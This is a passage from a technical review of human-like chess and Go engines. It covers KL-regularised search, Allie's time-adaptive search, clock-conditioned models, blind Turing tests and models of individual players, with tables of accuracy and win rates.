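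Hsueh and Ikeda also found that Human SL plays too far from the opponent's last move. Go players tend to reply near that move, especially weaker players. They measured the distance between two successive moves by adding the horizontal distance, the vertical distance, and the larger of the two, so a stone directly beside the last one is at distance 2. In games from the Fox Go server, the average was 6.56 for 16 kyu players and 8.77 for 9 dans. Moves sampled from Human SL averaged 11.58 at 16 kyu and 10.44 at 9 dan, so its weaker setting played farther away than its stronger one, the reverse of the human pattern.

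Stray probability on absurd moves could explain some of this distance, because most of the board is far from the last move, but it can't explain all of it, because the most likely moves were also too far away. Hsueh and Ikeda describe Human SL as working without the preceding positions. If so, the network has no information about where the opponent just played and can't favour nearby replies.

Their correction multiplies each move's probability by a weight that is highest up to distance 4, falls linearly to distance 14, and stays low beyond that. They chose a steeper slope for weaker players. A nearby move gets 26 times the weight of a distant one at 16 kyu, and four times at 9 dan. In one game between 1 kyu players, White replied right next to Black's last stone. The correction raised Human SL's probability for this reply from 7.7% to 41.3%, and lowered its probability for a large move elsewhere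 from 72.0% to 24.1%.

Over all the test games, the distance correction raised move-matching accuracy from 40.0% to 46.8% at 16 kyu and from 56.3% to 57.8% at 9 dan. Knowing the previous moves had also helped chess models most at low ratings. The correction had little effect on the engine's strength. The 2 dan version became somewhat weaker when playing the likeliest move, but the versions that sampled their moves remained too weak. Human SL still needed an exponent, so Hsueh and Ikeda tried several with the correction in place, playing 100 games for each setting.

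| Exponent ρ | 8 kyu setting | 3 kyu setting | 2 dan setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (sampling) | 31% | 37% | 29% |
| 1.05 | 36% | 49% | 36% |
| 1.10 | 36% | 63% | 36% |
| 1.20 | 51% | 73% | 48% |
| 1.50 | 57% | 78% | 71% |
| 2.00 | 67% | 79% | 72% |
| Likeliest move | 76% | 94% | 84% |

Exponents of 1.20, 1.05 and 1.20 brought the win rates close to 50%. Hsueh and Ikeda saw no pattern that would give the right exponent for other ranks, so a developer would have to find it by trial for each rank and each new network. The margins of error are up to 10 percentage points either way, which makes neighbouring settings hard to tell apart. Programs also have their own weaknesses, so an engine that wins half its games against GNU Go may not win half against people ranked 8 kyu.

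### Search that stays close to human play

An exponent above 1 makes popular moves more likely, whether they are good or bad. If 70% of players choose the weaker of two moves, an exponent of 2 raises that to 84%. To favour the better move, a program needs to estimate how good each move is, which it can do by searching. But adding search to the original Maia made its predictions less accurate. KL-regularised search addresses this by penalising departures from the predicted probabilities of human moves.

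The one-step case shows how the penalty works. Let τ(a) be the probability that people play move a, Q(a) the estimated chance of winning after it, and π(a) the probability with which the program will play it. The program chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

The first sum is the program's expected chance of winning. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from τ. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π gives more probability to moves that people seldom play. The number λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

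At the maximum, the program can't gain by shifting a little probability from one move to another. The derivative of the expression with respect to π(a) must therefore have the same value, μ, for every move:

Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ = μ

Solving for π(a), and choosing μ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π(a) = τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ) / Σ_b τ(b) e^(Q(b)/λ)

Each move thus keeps its human probability, multiplied by a factor that rises with its value.

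Suppose people play move A 70% of the time and move B 30%, but B is better, with a winning chance of 0.60 against 0.50. At λ = 0.1, the program multiplies B's weight relative to A's by e^((0.60 − 0.50)/0.1), or about 2.72. The weights are then 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82 for B and 0.70 for A, so the program plays B 54% of the time. At λ = 0.05, the factor is 7.39 and the program plays B 76% of the time. At λ = 1, it plays B only 32% of the time, hardly more often than people do.

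Always playing B would be a mistake at λ = 0.1. The expected winning chance would be 0.60, but subtracting the penalty of 0.1 × log(1/0.30), or 0.12, leaves 0.48. Copying people exactly gives 0.53 with no penalty, and the 0.54 mixture gives slightly more.

The formula penalizes blunders much more heavily. Suppose the model predicts that people play a certain move 5% of the time, and the move cuts the winning chance from 0.50 to 0.05. At λ = 0.1, the program plays it less than once in a thousand times. This is useful when the 5% is an error in the model, but it is a drawback when people really do make the mistake. If 60% of beginners grab a pawn that cuts their winning chance from 0.50 to 0.10, the same λ reduces the capture rate to under 3%. An engine that imitates beginners therefore needs a larger λ than one that imitates experts.

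*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the visit counts in AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search already approximately solve a closely related problem, with the divergence in the opposite direction. The search gives moves that the policy favours a bonus, U, which can be multiplied by a constant c. A large c keeps the search close to the policy, and a small c lets the values dominate. If the policy comes from an imitation model instead of self-play, the search stays close to human play.

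They tested this with three of the original Maia networks and a Go network they trained on professional games. Each search ran 50 simulations. The table gives move-matching accuracy (%) for the kind of player each network imitates.

| Network | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
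| Maia 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

With a suitable c, search made all four networks better at predicting people. The improvement was tiny for Maia 1100 and largest for Maia 1900, which also did best with a smaller c. We would expect this if stronger players look further ahead and care about smaller differences between moves. With c = 0.5, all four did worse than with no search because the values had too much weight. The same was probably true in the original Maia experiments, in which case search itself was not the problem.

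Search made the engines much stronger too. Jacob and colleagues played 1,000 games at each setting between a network with search and the same network without it, sampling the moves of both. At some settings, the network with search won more than 90% of the games and still predicted human moves better. A 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points. Maia 1900 needs this kind of boost because without search it plays hundreds of points below the 1900-rated players it imitates. The weakest Maia plays above the level of the players it imitates, and each later network improves by much less than the players do. Averaging over many players removes individual mistakes at every level, but it doesn't replace the calculation that strong players also do. Jacob and colleagues did not play their engines against people, so they showed that search could close the gap with strong players, but not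 that it did so at any particular setting.

Jacob and colleagues extended the idea to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. They tested it on the "no-press" version, in which players can't negotiate. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search can't handle simultaneous moves, so they started from a method called Hedge, which simulates many rounds of the same decision. After each round, Hedge calculates how much better or worse every action would have done than its current policy. It adds this difference, called regret, to a running total for each action and makes actions with high totals more likely. The new version, piKL-hedge, also penalizes each player for departing from the human policy.

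Jacob and colleagues proved that piKL-hedge converges to an equilibrium in which no player can do better by changing policy while the others keep theirs, once the penalty for playing unlike people is counted. Existing regret-based methods predicted expert players' moves poorly. piKL-hedge predicted them as well as pure imitation did and scored better against a set of earlier programs.

The last test was in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. With the penalty added, an existing search method predicted human play at least as well as imitation did, and the team's score improved greatly. Researchers later used the same penalty to build partners for people.

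### Allie: longer search where people think longer

Zhang and colleagues used search of this kind to match Allie to players across nearly the whole rating range. Engines usually run the same number of simulations for every move, but people recapture a piece almost at once and may spend half a minute on a difficult decision. Allie already predicts how long a person would think, so its developers made the search proportional to that time:

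number of simulations = c × predicted thinking time

Here c is a new constant, which Zhang and colleagues set so that the average was 50 simulations. A position where a person would think for ten seconds gets five times as much search as one where they would think for two. Extra simulations normally weaken the influence of the human policy, because λ shrinks with the square root of their number. The developers corrected for this, so Allie looks further ahead in difficult positions but penalizes unusual moves just as strongly.

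Five engines then played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess over several weeks. One was the original Maia, using whichever of its nine networks was closest to the opponent's rating. The other four were versions of Allie. One sampled its moves at the opponent's rating, without search, and another always played the most likely move with the rating set to 2500. The last two added search to the sampling version, one with a fixed 50 simulations per move and one with the adaptive rule.

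To measure the engines' strength, Zhang and colleagues grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and calculated each engine's performance rating in each band. This is the opponents' average rating plus an adjustment for the engine's score, taken from FIDE's table. For example, an engine that scores 75% against opponents who average 1500 has a performance rating of 1500 + 193 = 1693. The error is the difference between the performance rating and the opponents' average.

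| Engine | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, likeliest move | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Below a rating of 2100, Maia and the version of Allie that samples moves without search were both roughly evenly matched with their opponents. Against players above 2400, Allie scored only 11.1% and Maia 12.5%. Maia's low score is unsurprising because its strongest network imitates 1900-rated players. Allie had trained on games by stronger players, but even when it always played the move that 2500-rated players most often choose, it performed at 2260 against them.

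Adaptive search closed this gap at the highest ratings but did not improve the match at the lowest. Its performance rating of 1196 against 1100-rated opponents implies a score of about 63%, compared with 55% for sampling alone. Using one value of λ for every level probably corrects too many of the mistakes that weak players make. An engine that searched less at low ratings, or stayed closer to the human policy there, might do better than any of the five.

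Some of the mean error of 49 points is also due to chance. If the games were split evenly among the five engines and eight rating bands, each combination would have about 190, and a performance rating based on that many games is typically off by about 25 points. Even a perfectly matched engine would show a mean error of about 20. Zhang and colleagues describe Allie's strength against its best opponents as that of "a fellow grandmaster", but these were Lichess ratings, and the usual grandmaster threshold of 2500 is on FIDE's scale. A player rated 2500 on Lichess is rated higher than about 99.6% of the site's players.

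Adaptive search used no more computation on average than fixed search, yet it performed 210 points better against the strongest opponents. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that human-like reasoning at critical moments helps an engine reach expert level. Another explanation may be that extra search is more useful in difficult positions, and human thinking times are a good guide to which positions are difficult. An engine that recognised them in another way might gain as much. Both kinds of search also slightly raised Allie's move-matching accuracy, the usual measure of how human-like an engine is. For players rated 2300 and above, Allie matched moves more accurately with adaptive search than without search.

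After the games, Zhang and colleagues invited the players, who all knew they had faced a program, to fill in a survey. In it, 38.6% strongly agreed that Allie was enjoyable to play, compared with 27.5% for Maia. The difference was smaller on whether the engine was human-like, with 28.9% strongly agreeing for Allie and 24.8% for Maia.

The players' comments are more revealing than the percentages. One rated 1640 said that Allie without search resigned "at the exact time a human would". Another, rated 2038, had won twice when the same version gave away a piece, and wrote that the loss "seemed to come out of nowhere". The player added that other people sometimes do this too, but that no tactic or plan could explain it. An opponent would see blunders like these if stray probability led the model to pick a bad move.

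Players still noticed oddities in Allie's play with adaptive search. One player, rated 1998, noticed that it took a few seconds over a capture that a person would have planned a move earlier. Another, rated 2004, thought its least human habit was trading pieces when it was already a piece down, because a person would keep the position complicated and hope for a mistake. Many players complained about blunders late in the game. Yet Allie's move-matching accuracy rises towards the end of a game, so an engine can predict most endgame moves correctly and still play an occasional move that spoils the impression of a human opponent.

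### Aiming the search at a rank

The penalty in KL-regularised search isn't tied to a particular playing strength, so a developer has to find the λ that gives the right strength. In *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, Chen, Shih and Wu (2025) instead trained a Go network to estimate a player's strength from each move, and used the estimate to guide the search.

Their network gives every move in a position a strength score, β, as well as the usual policy and value. It learned from Fox games in 11 rank groups, from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan, with 45,000 games in each. In each training step, the program draws seven moves from every group and averages their scores. It then adjusts the network so that the averages are more likely to fall in the right order. The probability that group i belongs above group j is

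e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

so a lead of one point gives 73%. A single move reveals little about a player, but the averages are informative. From 15 games by players of one rank, the network could name the right group more than 80% of the time.

To play at a chosen rank, the search compares each move's score, averaged over the positions it has explored after that move, with the typical score for the rank. It subtracts a multiple of the size of the difference from the policy's probability before calculating U. A move that looks too strong or too weak for the rank therefore gets fewer simulations.

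Chen and colleagues tested each rank setting of the first version against the same reference engine, and none won more than 6% of its games. The search explores many moves that rarely occur in human games, and the network had learned nothing useful about them. Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding a twelfth group, made up of random legal moves, to the training data and training the network to rank it as the weakest. The reference engine was the corrected version set to 5 dan. Against it, the corrected version won 4.0% of games at the 3–5 kyu setting, 20.8% at 1 dan and 73.6% at 9 dan.

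In Go, the failed version matched human moves more often than the corrected one (52.9% to 51.3%), but lost nearly every game against it. In chess, the failed version was worse at both predicting human moves and winning games.

Chen and colleagues also tested an older method, which runs a normal search and then picks a move at random, giving each move odds that depend on how often the search visited it. Making the odds more even weakens the engine. This method could reach a range of strengths, but it matched only 42.6% of human moves in Go, compared with 50.4% for the same search without adjustment. In chess the figures were 40.2% and 46.6%. The earlier comparison of weakened chess engines covered only limits on search depth. These results suggest that added randomness also makes play less human.

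The chess version of the new method matched 47.2% of moves, but its strength settings were too close together. Against the engine's own 1600–1799 setting, the 2400–2599 setting won 84.8% of games and the 1000–1199 setting won 17.2%. By the Elo formula, players that far apart should score about 99% and 3%. The settings span roughly 570 points, while the players they represent span 1,400. Chen and colleagues played these games between programs, so even settings in the right order may be far from the human levels they are named after.

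### Similar predictions, different strength

In the newest comparison, from October 2026, Marcus compared his own engine, Chessbook-1, with Maia-3 and Allie 2.0, a much larger successor to the Allie of the live study. He built Chessbook-1 for training games on the chess site Chessbook and designed it to play like a random Lichess opponent at any rating and time control. The test positions came from September 2026, after the training data of all three models ended.

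| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on blitz positions | Grade for matching strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessbook-1 | 199 million | 57.3% | 81 out of 100 |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.3% | 56 out of 100 |
| Allie 2.0 | 5.6 billion | 57.5% | 48 out of 100 |

The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error. The models also gave the human's move nearly the same average probability over the 28,000 positions: 27.3% for Chessbook-1, 27.6% for Maia-3 and 27.9% for Allie 2.0. On a second set of 30,000 positions from all time controls, Allie 2.0 was about a point more accurate than the other two in most rating bands. Maia-3 was at a disadvantage on this set because it trained only on blitz and without the hurried moves at the end of games. Stockfish limited to the player's rating matched the human's move 24% to 40% of the time.

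The models differed much more in strength. According to Marcus, Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings, and Allie 2.0 drifts from the intended strength at both ends of the scale. Allie 2.0 was the best predictor overall but had the lowest grade for strength. Similarly, the better predictor in the Go experiments was the weaker engine. The grades are not in Elo points, so they don't show whether Allie 2.0 matches its opponents better or worse than the original Allie did with adaptive search.

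Marcus chose the tests and the grading scale himself, and strength is the quality he set out to improve. The near-tie in blitz is more convincing than the strength grades because it gives his model no advantage. *Allie the Chess Bot*, by Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, offers little to compare with Marcus's results. It says that version 2 performs significantly better than the original, runs faster and supports all time controls, but gives no figures for how closely it matches a player's strength.

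## How can we tell whether an engine plays like a person?

Developers usually cite move-matching accuracy as evidence that an engine is human-like. It is easy to measure, because Lichess supplies millions of positions along with the moves people chose. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), a project to model individual players, calls this test "essentially an extensive human study", since the players were choosing naturally and did not know they were being tested. But the engine only has to predict the next move in a game between two people. It never has to continue from a position that its own odd moves have created, and nobody has to find it convincing as an opponent.

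### From accuracy to likelihood

The highest possible accuracy is unknown, so a model that scores 57% could be almost perfect or far from it. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much probability the model gives to each move.

Suppose that eight out of ten players choose move A in a certain position and two choose move B. One model gives the moves probabilities of 80% and 20%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. Both rank A first, so both have an accuracy of 80%, although only the first has learned how often people play each move. Likelihood separates them. To calculate it, multiply the probabilities that a model gave to the ten moves people played, then take the tenth root:

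(0.8⁸ × 0.2²)^(1/10) = 0.61

(0.6⁸ × 0.4²)^(1/10) = 0.55

A third model that gives A 99% and B 1% also has an accuracy of 80%, but its likelihood is only 0.39 because people choose B far more often than it predicts. The 80/20 model has the highest possible likelihood here. *Learning to Imitate with Less* reports perplexity, which is 1 divided by this likelihood, so lower is better. The first two models have perplexities of 1.65 and 1.81.

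Some other alternatives to accuracy are less reliable. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) also counts a prediction as correct if the human's move is among the model's top three, to allow for variety in people's choices. All three models in the example would score 100% on that test. *UniMaia* takes the ordinary average of the probabilities given to the human moves, which is the chance that a move sampled from the model matches the person's. This average is 0.68 for the 80/20 model but 0.79 for the 99/1 model, so it rewards overconfidence.

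The choice of measure can change which model scores higher. On one set of rapid games, *UniMaia* reports an accuracy of 56.0% for Allie and 54.9% for a version of UniMaia trained with clock information. By average probability, the UniMaia version scores higher, with 44.3% to Allie's 43.5%.

Likelihood also understates how much absurd moves stand out to an opponent. If a model shifts 5% of its probability from sensible moves to absurd ones, its likelihood falls by only about 5%, from 0.61 to 0.58 in the example. To find out how an engine errs, researchers have to look at the moves it would play.

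### What the usual filters remove

Most published accuracy figures, like those from the first Maia test, leave out the opening and moves made in time trouble. Microsoft's *The human side of AI for chess* explains that the Maia team dropped hurried moves because players may be choosing them at random. Microsoft says the team also dropped each player's first ten moves, but Zhang and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, dropped five.

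The opening filter keeps a model from gaining accuracy just by learning popular sequences. But because the filter excludes openings from the test, an engine set to beginner level could play openings that no beginner knows without lowering its test score, though its opponents would see them in every game.

Researchers usually discard the rest of a game once either player has dropped below 30 seconds, which also removes moves that were not hurried. In one large sample of blitz games from May 2026, this filter and the one that removes openings together discarded 29% of all positions. Monroe and colleagues kept the openings when they trained Maia-3 but discarded play in time trouble, so its training data lacks the part of the game where players make the most mistakes.

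### Adding the clock

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, put these positions back. They added four tokens to Maia-3's network design, which has a token for each square. One holds the time control, two hold the players' remaining time, and the last holds the time spent on each of the previous eight half-moves. They also trained an otherwise identical model with all the time inputs set to zero. Both models have about 23 million parameters and learned from the same Lichess games, which included blitz, rapid and the even faster bullet games.

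The test set contained 1,485,359 positions from May 2026, after the training data ended. The table groups them by the share of starting time the player had left.

| Time left | Accuracy with clock | Accuracy without | People's average thinking time | Predicted with clock | Predicted without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 54.76% | 54.18% | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.2 s |
| 20–50% | 59.41% | 58.60% | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.5 s |
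| 5–20% | 59.60% | 58.45% | 2.4 s | 2.5 s | 4.2 s |
| Under 5% | 59.05% | 56.61% | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 3.1 s |

Over all positions, the clock raised accuracy by 0.73 points, from 55.46% to 56.19%. The gain was 2.45 points in severe time trouble, when a player had under 5% of the time left (less than nine seconds in a three-minute game). These positions made up only 3% of the test, so they added less than 0.1 points to the overall gain. A developer who looked only at the overall gain might therefore decide that the clock wasn't worth the effort. Three shorter pairs of training runs gave similar results, with average gains of 0.61 points overall and 2.36 in severe time trouble.

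In the table, both models also predicted hurried moves more accurately than moves made with plenty of time. This casts doubt on the reason for the time filter, because hurried moves would be hard to predict if they were close to random. Hurried moves tend to come late in the game, when Zhang and colleagues also found play more predictable, so the type of position may explain some of the difference.

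The models differed more clearly in their mistakes. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from each model and used Stockfish to measure the centipawn loss. People lost an average of 60 centipawns per move with plenty of time and 136 in severe time trouble. In severe time trouble, the model with the clock was within 1.4 centipawns of the human average, which is inside the margin of error, while its twin without the clock lost 14.9 centipawns less than people did. With plenty of time, the twin lost slightly more than people did, because it had learned a compromise between two situations that it couldn't distinguish.

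In severe time trouble, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4%, and the twin on 9.5%. The twin made about a sixth fewer blunders than people did, even though its overall accuracy was almost as good as the other model's.

The clock itself affected how well the model played. Because positions in time trouble also look different on the board, Dziwniel and Lu tested this by keeping the boards the same and changing only the time inputs. When they gave the model a comfortable amount of time in positions where the human had almost none, its blunder rate fell from 11.4% to 9.0%. On a separate sample, they gradually reduced the remaining time from 100% to 2%, and the blunder rate rose from 5.2% to 8.8%.

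The largest difference was in thinking time, where the average error was 2.33 seconds with the clock and 3.45 without it. In severe time trouble, an engine that used the twin's predictions to time its moves would spend about three seconds on moves that people play in just over one. Opponents would probably notice, and the engine might run out of time.

Both models predict a separate range of thinking times for each legal move, so in the same position they can predict a fast recapture or a slow, risky sacrifice. When Dziwniel and Lu removed the move-specific predictions from the model with the clock, its average error rose to 3.75 seconds. Allie makes one prediction for the whole position, which may be why its opponents complained that it sometimes paused when only one move made sense.

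The clock had a mixed effect on predictions of resignations. When the model with the clock predicted that a player would resign, it was right 29% of the time, compared with 20% for the twin without it. But it predicted 45% of the actual resignations, compared with 50% for the twin.

Dziwniel and Lu also trained a 79-million-parameter version with the clock and compared it with the largest Maia-3, which is about the same size. They began with Maia-3's own filters and then removed them.

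| Test positions | Number | Maia-3 | Model with clock | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz with Maia-3's filters | 515,927 | 57.46% | 57.88% | 0.42 points |
| All blitz positions | 721,907 | 57.04% | 57.60% | 0.56 points |
| All time controls | 1,485,359 | 55.45% | 56.79% | 1.34 points |

In severe time trouble, Dziwniel and Lu's model led Maia-3 by 4.92 points. Maia-3 had trained only on blitz games, and its training data excluded these positions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clock. To test that effect, Dziwniel and Lu replaced the clock readings in their model's test positions with readings from random positions at the same time control. This removed 4.3 points of the lead, so the model's advantage in time trouble depended mostly on correct clock readings.

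The results for move quality, blunders and thinking time come from one full training run of each model. Dziwniel and Lu did not test either model against human opponents, and they note that matching human statistics more closely may not make an engine seem more realistic.

### The same number of mistakes, or the same mistakes?

A weakened Stockfish could blunder as often as people do and still make different mistakes, so matching people's blunder rate is not enough to make an engine human-like. Error rates are informative only alongside likelihood, which measures the probability the model assigns to the mistakes people actually make.

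Average centipawn loss can also mislead because a centipawn matters less when one side is far ahead. Lichess converts an evaluation of c centipawns into an estimated winning chance, in per cent, with the formula

100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

By this formula, losing 100 centipawns from an even position lowers a player's winning chance by about 9 percentage points, while dropping from 800 centipawns ahead to 700 lowers it by only 2. An engine could therefore match the human average centipawn loss by playing too carelessly in won games and too precisely in close ones.

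A developer could check an engine's games for two patterns that are much stronger in human play than in computer play. Regan, Biswas and Zhou found both by comparing large collections of human and computer chess games. First, the average error grows with either side's advantage, much more sharply for people than for computers. Second, at almost any given evaluation, people score 2–3% less when it is their turn to move than when it is their opponent's, probably because the player to move has the next chance to make a mistake. Computers hardly show this second effect.

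Cheat detection offers more tests of this kind, since its purpose is to tell computer play from human play. According to *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020), a Go program that estimates its chance of winning at 98% or more starts to play moves that give away points, because it is built only to win. A player who does the same, or whose moves are consistently about as good as KataGo's first choices, comes under suspicion. There was no proof of who had cheated in the games the paper examined, but a developer testing an engine knows which player is the program.

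Patterns across several moves can also reveal an engine, as when KataGo's Human SL plays too far from the opponent's last move. An engine that samples every move from the predictions for a whole rating group may attack like one member of the group and defend like another, producing a game that no single person would play, even if each move is plausible by itself.

### Blind tests

Allie's opponents knew they were playing a program, which makes their survey answers hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues called for a proper Turing test, in which players face either a program or a person of similar strength without knowing which. *Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024) describes a blind experiment, though without opponents of similar strength. It had 24 players, with an average rating equivalent to about 1560 in Lichess blitz. Each played two games against each of four opponents: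 a person rated 1136, Maia 1100, Stockfish at skill level 4 out of 20, and Stockfish at full strength.

Each game started from a different, roughly even position reached after nine moves, and each side had five minutes. The experimenter entered the opponent's moves, taking about ten seconds for each, so the players could not use speed to tell an engine from a human. The players thought aloud during the game and afterwards judged whether their opponent was a human or an engine.

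| Opponent | Games in which players judged it human |
|---|---|
| Person | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| Maia 1100 | 33 of 48 (69%) |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 12 of 48 (25%) |

Players took Maia for a human almost exactly as often as they did the real person. But with 48 games for each, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 20 percentage points, so the experiment couldn't have detected a modest gap.

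Strength is a more serious problem. The players mostly beat the human opponent and Maia, and mostly lost to both versions of Stockfish. Someone who judged every weak opponent human and every strong one a machine would have produced much the same results. Stronger players were somewhat more likely to think Maia was human. Eisma and colleagues suggest that they may be better at recognising human-like moves. But stronger players also rated Maia as weaker, so they may instead have thought it was human because they expected an engine to play better.

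The players' spoken comments are better evidence that style mattered. They used words such as "strange" and "weird" most often when playing the weakened Stockfish, even more than when playing the full-strength version, which beat them easily. This suggests they noticed something odd about the weakened engine's mistakes and weren't just reacting to an engine's strength.

The players also disagreed about whether a missed checkmate by the weakened Stockfish was a sign of a machine or a person. In 14 of 48 games, they judged the real person to be an engine, sometimes because of simple mistakes they thought a weak program would make.

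*Identification of Play Styles in Universal Fighting Engine* (2021) found similar disagreement in a fighting game. Three experienced players watched five clips and judged whether each of the ten fighters was a human or an AI. They got eight, six and two right. The player who got eight right associated smooth movement with AI.

*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a system that joins a language model to a Leela network. One version received the network's internal numbers as well as a text summary of its output, and the other received only the text. The judges were 12 players rated at least 1700 who had passed a screening test on recorded games. They took the first version for a human in 61% of trials and the second in 28%. The first version also matched human moves more often (53% compared with 45%).

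A result of 61% is hard to judge without knowing how often the same people believe a real person is human. In the experiment by Eisma and colleagues, that figure was only 71%. A fair test therefore needs human opponents as a control, and they should be as strong as the engine.

### What counts as passing

*Navigates Like Me* (2023), a study of how AI characters move through video games, had judges compare a person's behaviour with an AI's and choose the more human-like. An AI passed if the judges' accuracy was not significantly different from chance. This test is easy to pass when the sample is small. With 48 judgments, an AI would fail for being recognisable only if at least 32 were correct. An AI that judges could identify 60% of the time would still pass nearly four times in five. A small study should therefore report the range of detection rates consistent with its data, as well as whether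 the AI passed.

Tests can also record how sure the judges are. In a 2011 Go tournament, whose rules are on computer-go.info, people graded each opponent from A, definitely a computer, to E, definitely not. A judge who answered A gained 2 points if the opponent was a program and lost 3 if it was a person. A judge who gave the more cautious answer, B, gained or lost 1. A therefore has a higher expected score than B only if the judge is more than two-thirds sure, which discourages overconfident guesses. The organisers excluded the 30% of players with the lowest win rates from the final results, so that a program could not win by playing terribly and passing for a beginner.

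Larger samples should be possible online. The Maia team's site, Maia Chess, has a game called Bot-or-Not in which visitors look through a chess game and guess which player was the bot. People who read through a game may notice different things from people who play in it, so the two tests could give different results.

### Do the statistics agree with people's impressions?

Statistical measures and people's judgments agree when the differences between engines are large. Maia predicts human moves much better than ordinary engines do, and players took it for a person much more often than they did weakened Stockfish. The two versions tested by S I and colleagues also ranked in the same order on both measures. In the fighting-game study, the player whose style was statistically closest to the AI's was also the one viewers identified correctly least often.

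None of these blind tests compared models as close as today's best chess imitators, which are often within a percentage point of each other in accuracy. There is good reason to doubt that such small differences predict what an opponent will notice, because accuracy is an average over all positions, while one bizarre move can be enough to expose an engine. If an engine plays such a move once in 100 turns, its accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, but about a third of its 40-move games will contain at least one.

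People's impressions are also an imperfect standard, because they depend on what each judge expects of computers, and those expectations are often wrong. An engine could pass as human more often by playing to a stereotype, for example by making human-looking mistakes more often than people do in real games. Seeming human matters most for a sparring partner. A program that warns a learner about likely mistakes needs accurate probabilities, even if it doesn't seem human.

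### What a claim of human-likeness should report

A developer who calls an engine human-like should first say which humans it resembles, giving their ratings, the site and the time control. Maia-3's accuracy was two points lower on the unfiltered test with all time controls than on its own filtered blitz test, so the developer should also report which positions the filters removed and how the model does on them. The developer should report likelihood alongside accuracy and score every model on the same positions.

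The developer should test the engine with the same move-selection method and timing it will use against people. The developer should also report its blunder rates alongside human rates for the same positions, broken down by rating and time left, because an overall average can look human even when the engine plays too well in some situations and too badly in others.

A developer needs a blind test to support the claim that people can't tell the engine from a human. In this test, judges should play both the engine and people of the same strength. The engine should use its own timing and play from the first move, because thinking time and openings could give it away, and the experiment by Eisma and colleagues removed both clues. The developer should also report how often the judges mistook people for engines. Without such a test, a developer with good likelihood and blunder figures can claim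 only that the engine predicts people's moves well and makes mistakes about as often as they do.

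## Can a model imitate one particular player?

A Maia model set to 1500 predicts what players rated 1500 usually do, but two players with that rating may play very differently. One may attack at every chance while the other trades pieces and waits for the endgame. A coach needs to know which mistakes a particular pupil makes, and a teammate needs to know what a particular partner will do next. Researchers have therefore built models of individual players and trained partners to suit 23 of them.

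### Recognising a player from their moves

A model of one player is only worth building if players of similar strength make noticeably different choices. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, tested this by trying to identify players from their moves alone. They adapted a method that recognises speakers by their voices. A network takes the board before and after each of the player's moves and turns the move into 320 numbers. A transformer then combines all the moves of a game into 512 numbers, called an embedding. The player's embedding is the average over many games.

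Each training step uses 20 games from each of 40 players. For every game, the program computes a similarity score S_k with each player k, based on the angle between the game's embedding and the average of that player's other games. The loss is

−log(e^(S_own) / Σ_k e^(S_k))

where S_own is the score for the person who actually played. The loss is low when a game lies close to the same player's other games and far from everyone else's.

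The network learns to compare players in general, so it can also recognise people whose games it never trained on. It needs some games by each candidate, and it picks the candidate whose embedding is closest to the unknown player's. With 100 games from the unknown player and 100 from each of 2,844 candidates, it correctly identified 98% of 578 new players. When the moves up to move 15 were left out of each game, it identified 86%. With 41,184 candidates, it identified 54%. It identified only 31% of 408 leading online players, probably because it had trained on amateurs.

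The network recognised more than players' ratings. Among 522 players all rated between 1900 and 2000, it correctly identified 92.5%, again without the openings.

### Fine-tuning Maia on one player's games

An embedding of this kind can identify a player but can't choose a move. To get models that play, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, 2020) fine-tuned Maia 1900 separately for each of 400 Lichess players, continuing its training on that player's games. Starting from a Maia closer to the player's own rating made little difference.

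The table compares these models with the original Maia nearest to each player's rating. It also includes Maia4All, a later method that needs far fewer games. The two methods were tested on different players, so only the changes are roughly comparable.

| Method | Games from the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
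| Fine-tuning | 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |
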